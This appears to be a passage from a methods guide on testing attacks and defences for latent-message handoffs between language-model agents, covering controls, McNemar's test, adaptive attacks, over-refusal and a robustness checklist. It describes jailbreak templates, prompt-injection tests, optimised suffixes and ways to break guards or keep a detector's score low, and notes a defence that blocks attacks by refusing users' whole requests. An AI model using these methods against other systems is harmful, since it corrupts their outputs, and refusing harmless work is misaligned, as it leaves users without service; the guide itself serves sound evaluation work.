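A random direction of equal size shows whether an attack depends on where it pushes the message or only on how hard. Wang and colleagues draw a tensor R of random numbers with the same shape as the attack's change Δ, then rescale it:

R′ = R · ‖Δ‖/‖R‖.

They rescale each altered tensor separately and add a control perturbation, R′, at the same layer, position and strength as the attack's perturbation, Δ. If R′ does as much damage as Δ, the damage is not specific to Δ.

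The attack and the random-vector control must be compared at exactly the same settings, which is easy to get wrong. For the critic's handoff, Wang and colleagues' summary compares an accuracy of 0.487 under attack with 0.904 under random vectors. Their detailed results indicate that the first figure comes from strength 5 and the second from strength 6. At strength 6, accuracy under attack was 0.345, so the mismatch understates the attack's effect, though the same mistake could exaggerate an effect in another paper.

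They used three random vectors per setting, which can also be too few. In the setting where the random results varied most, their average was almost the same as the attack vector's 0.593, so the comparison shows almost nothing. When random results vary this much, a tester needs dozens of vectors.

Checking that outputs are still valid distinguishes a wrong answer from a broken model. When Wang and colleagues changed keys and values in the planner's handoff at strength 4, accuracy at layer 21 fell by 0.850, to 0.020. They treat layers with many unusable replies as damaged generation, and their main result for this handoff is the drop of 0.434 at layer 18. If they had looked only at accuracy, they would have picked the larger drop at layer 21. The check also needs to test whether a reply is a permitted answer.

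Testing a handoff without a mapper rules out conversion error as the cause of a weakened defence, but this is possible only when the receiver can read the sender's cache directly. Baser and colleagues included this control in their injection tests. Without it, a supplier could reasonably have promised that a more accurate mapper would restore the receiver's defence.

Comparing a filter with one that drops the same share of messages at random shows whether it recognises bad messages or only benefits from discarding some. With no attack, Brito and Baquero's filter on written statements let through 146 of the 279 MB of cache data per question, so it discarded about 48%. Discarding 48% of specialists at random would remove the bad one on about 31 of the 65 questions. If the coordinator answered those 31 questions as accurately as it does behind the real filter with no attack (20 of 65), it would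 get 9 or 10 right. Behind the real filter, it got 10 and 9 right under the two crude cache attacks, so there is no sign that the filter recognised bad messages.

Brito and Baquero ran this control themselves on their trained detector, which did no better than random dropping once the attacker adapted to it.

### Counting flips with McNemar's test

Even with good controls, a difference between two runs may be due to chance. When both runs use the same questions, the best evidence comes from the questions whose result changed, and McNemar's exact test uses only those.

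Let b be the number of answers that flip from right to wrong and c the number that flip from wrong to right. If the attack makes no real difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. With n = b + c flips, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i flips out of n. (If b = c, p is 1.) A small p means that a fair coin would rarely give such a lopsided split.

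When Brito and Baquero multiplied one specialist's message by 8, all 21 correct answers became wrong and no wrong answer became right. The sum then has one term, so p = 2 × (1/2)²¹, or about 0.00000095, which is too small for chance to be a plausible explanation.

Their comparison of latent messages with text, with no attacker, is much less conclusive. On the same 65 questions, the coordinator got 22 right with latent messages and 15 with text, a gain of 7. They report p = 0.1435. The only split that fits both figures is 12 flips in favour of latent messages and 5 in favour of text:

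p = 2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188) / 131,072 ≈ 0.143.

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the test doesn't establish whether latent messages are better. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −1.5 to +23.1 percentage points. With twice as many questions and the same proportions, the split would be 24 flips to 10 and p would be 0.024.

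| Comparison on 65 questions | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack → message multiplied by 8 | 21 | 0 | 0.00000095 |
| No attack → lying specialist | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| No attack → reversed sign | 2 | 4 | 0.688 |
| Text → latent messages, Qwen3-4B | 5 | 12 | 0.143 |
| Text → latent messages, Qwen3-8B | 4 | 14 | 0.031 |

Brito and Baquero give the p-values. Some of the flip counts follow from their totals and p-values.

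The last row shows why pairing is worthwhile. The scores were 17 and 27 out of 65, and a test that treated them as separate samples would give p of about 0.06. The paired test ignores the questions that both systems got right or both got wrong, which makes the difference between the systems easier to detect.

The formula also means an experiment needs at least six flips to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Even with no flips in the other direction, five give p = 0.063 and six give 0.031. On Qwen and Llama, Baser and colleagues tried suffixes optimised through their stronger guard on only 10 requests per model. At most 4 of the 10 worked without the guard. Even if the guard had stopped all four, p would have been 0.125, so these tests could not have shown that it helped.

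A tester who runs many comparisons will find some small p-values by chance. Baser and colleagues ran 240 comparisons with jailbreak templates. If the handoff had no effect, about 6 of these would still show a significant rise at the 0.05 level. They found 93, far too many to explain by chance, though a few of the individual results may be due to it.

For model switching, they reported the worst of six switch counts and used a Bonferroni correction to account for having six chances to find an effect. This correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value had to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

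### Attacking the defence twice

A test of a defence should include honest messages, familiar attacks and conditions that the developers didn't train on. A defence tested only against its training attacker may have learned to recognise only that attacker. HandoffGuard, for example, protected Qwen much less well when Baser and colleagues changed the mapper without retraining the guard. Testers should use the honest messages to estimate the false-alarm rate, and report the uncertainty in that estimate. Brito and Baquero's size check rejected none of 253 honest messages, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.2%.

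The defence must then be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences for machine-learning classifiers, although their developers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and have to tune them to each defence. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues found much the same weakness in language-model defences.

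A supplier who runs a standard attack suite and reports that the attacks failed has not done an adaptive test, which requires identifying what the defence relies on and attacking that. For a detector, this means optimising the message to harm the receiver while keeping the detector's score low. For a trained correction such as HandoffGuard, it means training the sender through the correction, which is how Baser and colleagues broke it. Attacks using optimised suffixes had not exposed this weakness, so a tester should try several kinds of attack before concluding that none works.

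A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack could have succeeded. It should work on the undefended channel, and it should get stronger as the tester allows larger changes or more computation. Baser and colleagues' attack on the sender's input embeddings passes this check, since larger changes broke every system they tried. If an attack's success rate stays low no matter how large the changes or how much computation the tester allows, the most likely explanation is a bug in the attack code.

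The tester should also run the same kind of attack without knowledge of the defence. A large gap between the two results, as with HandoffGuard, means the protection depends on secrecy.

Adaptive tests take time, which helps explain why published ones are small. Optimising one suffix through a Ministral handoff took Baser and colleagues a median of 24 to 48 minutes on an H200 GPU, depending on the setting. At that rate, 40 requests take roughly 16 to 32 GPU-hours per setting, which is still a modest expense for a company that plans to sell the channel as secure.

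### What ordinary users lose

A utility test catches defences that stop attacks by making the system useless. It should cover accuracy, speed and refusals of harmless requests, including some that look suspicious. Baser and colleagues put 159 harmless instructions into the same templates that attackers use for jailbreaks. The standard HandoffGuard refused at most 1.3% of them in any template, which is good evidence that it responds to more than the template.

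Refusals can also be mistaken for resistance in the attack results. In the injection tests, the stronger version of HandoffGuard cut the attack success rate to zero, but mostly by refusing the user's whole request. It is better to sort every reply by whether the receiver did the user's task, followed the attacker, or did neither. A defence against injection should make the receiver do the user's task more often, and a lower attack success rate doesn't guarantee that.

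Single-token capability tests such as MMLU can fail to detect a collapse. After repeated handoffs, MMLU accuracy was still 71.2% when GSM8K accuracy had fallen to 8.0%. At least one utility test should therefore require a long answer that a program can check.

### Numbers that mislead

If a report gives only the strongest setting from a sweep, readers may mistake that worst case for a typical result. Wang and colleagues' strongest setting scored 0.434, but the middle half of their valid settings for the same kind of attack scored between 0.615 and 0.887.

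Selecting the lowest of many scores can make a harmless change look harmful. Suppose a change leaves true accuracy at 0.90, and a tester tries it in 25 settings with 113 problems each. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 25 scores will average about 0.845. A five-point drop found by a sweep therefore means little until the tester repeats the chosen setting on new problems. Wang and colleagues repeated theirs, and most of the effect remained.

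Counting changed answers exaggerates instability. In Baser and colleagues' tests, a different batch size changed most of the answers after a handoff but only 2.9% of the verdicts, or about seven in 240 requests. A tester who counted any change in wording as a successful attack would record attacks in most replies even with no attacker present. A two-point fall in harmful compliance might also result from a change in batch size alone.

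Repeating a deterministic run doesn't help show whether a result is due to chance. Brito and Baquero ran their main comparison two more times and got identical answers, because the models always chose the most probable token. They correctly describe this as a check on the software. Baser and colleagues ran a more informative check, letting the receiver sample its replies. Of 66 significant effects from the tests with plain requests, 64 kept their direction with an interval that excluded zero. The other two were apparent improvements in safety.

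Small subsets of questions can be just as misleading. With a lying specialist, Brito and Baquero's coordinator got 3 of 16 questions right on one subset and 6 of 16 on another. Each result alone would have suggested a different conclusion about the attack.

Automated judges add their own errors. Baser and colleagues calibrated their second judge on 100 replies that people had labelled. The two judges agreed on 91.2% of answers, but one headline result, an 8.8-point rise with a style-based jailbreak, shrank to 5.7 points under the second judge and was no longer statistically significant.

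### A checklist for a paper or product

The claim of robustness lacks adequate support if the answer to question 1, 2 or 8 is missing. Missing answers to the other questions make the reported numbers less certain.

1. Which attacker does the claim cover, and what can that attacker read, write and compute? Does the test use the same attacker?
2. Did the testers give the receiver the same attack to read directly, with the same template and settings? If no native run exists, what did they use instead?
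3. Do the results for the undefended channel, with and without an attack, come from the same experiment as the defended results?
4. Did random changes of equal size, at the same layer and strength, do less damage than the attack? How many did the testers try?
5. Did someone check that the replies were valid answers, and read a sample of them?
6. Does a filter do better than discarding the same share of messages at random?
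7. How many results flipped in each direction, and does the difference survive a correction for the number of comparisons?
8. Did an attacker who knew the defence attack it in several ways, with methods that work on the undefended channel?
9. Does the defence still work with a sender, mapper and requests that its developers didn't use in training?
10. Did the testers choose settings and thresholds on separate data, and do they report typical results beside the most extreme?
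11. How often does the receiver finish the user's task, both in normal use and under attack? Does the evidence include long answers, harmless requests that look suspicious, the share of honest messages accepted and the total delay?
12. Do the tested weights, mapper, calibration data and numerical precision match the deployed ones, and who will repeat the tests when any of them changes?
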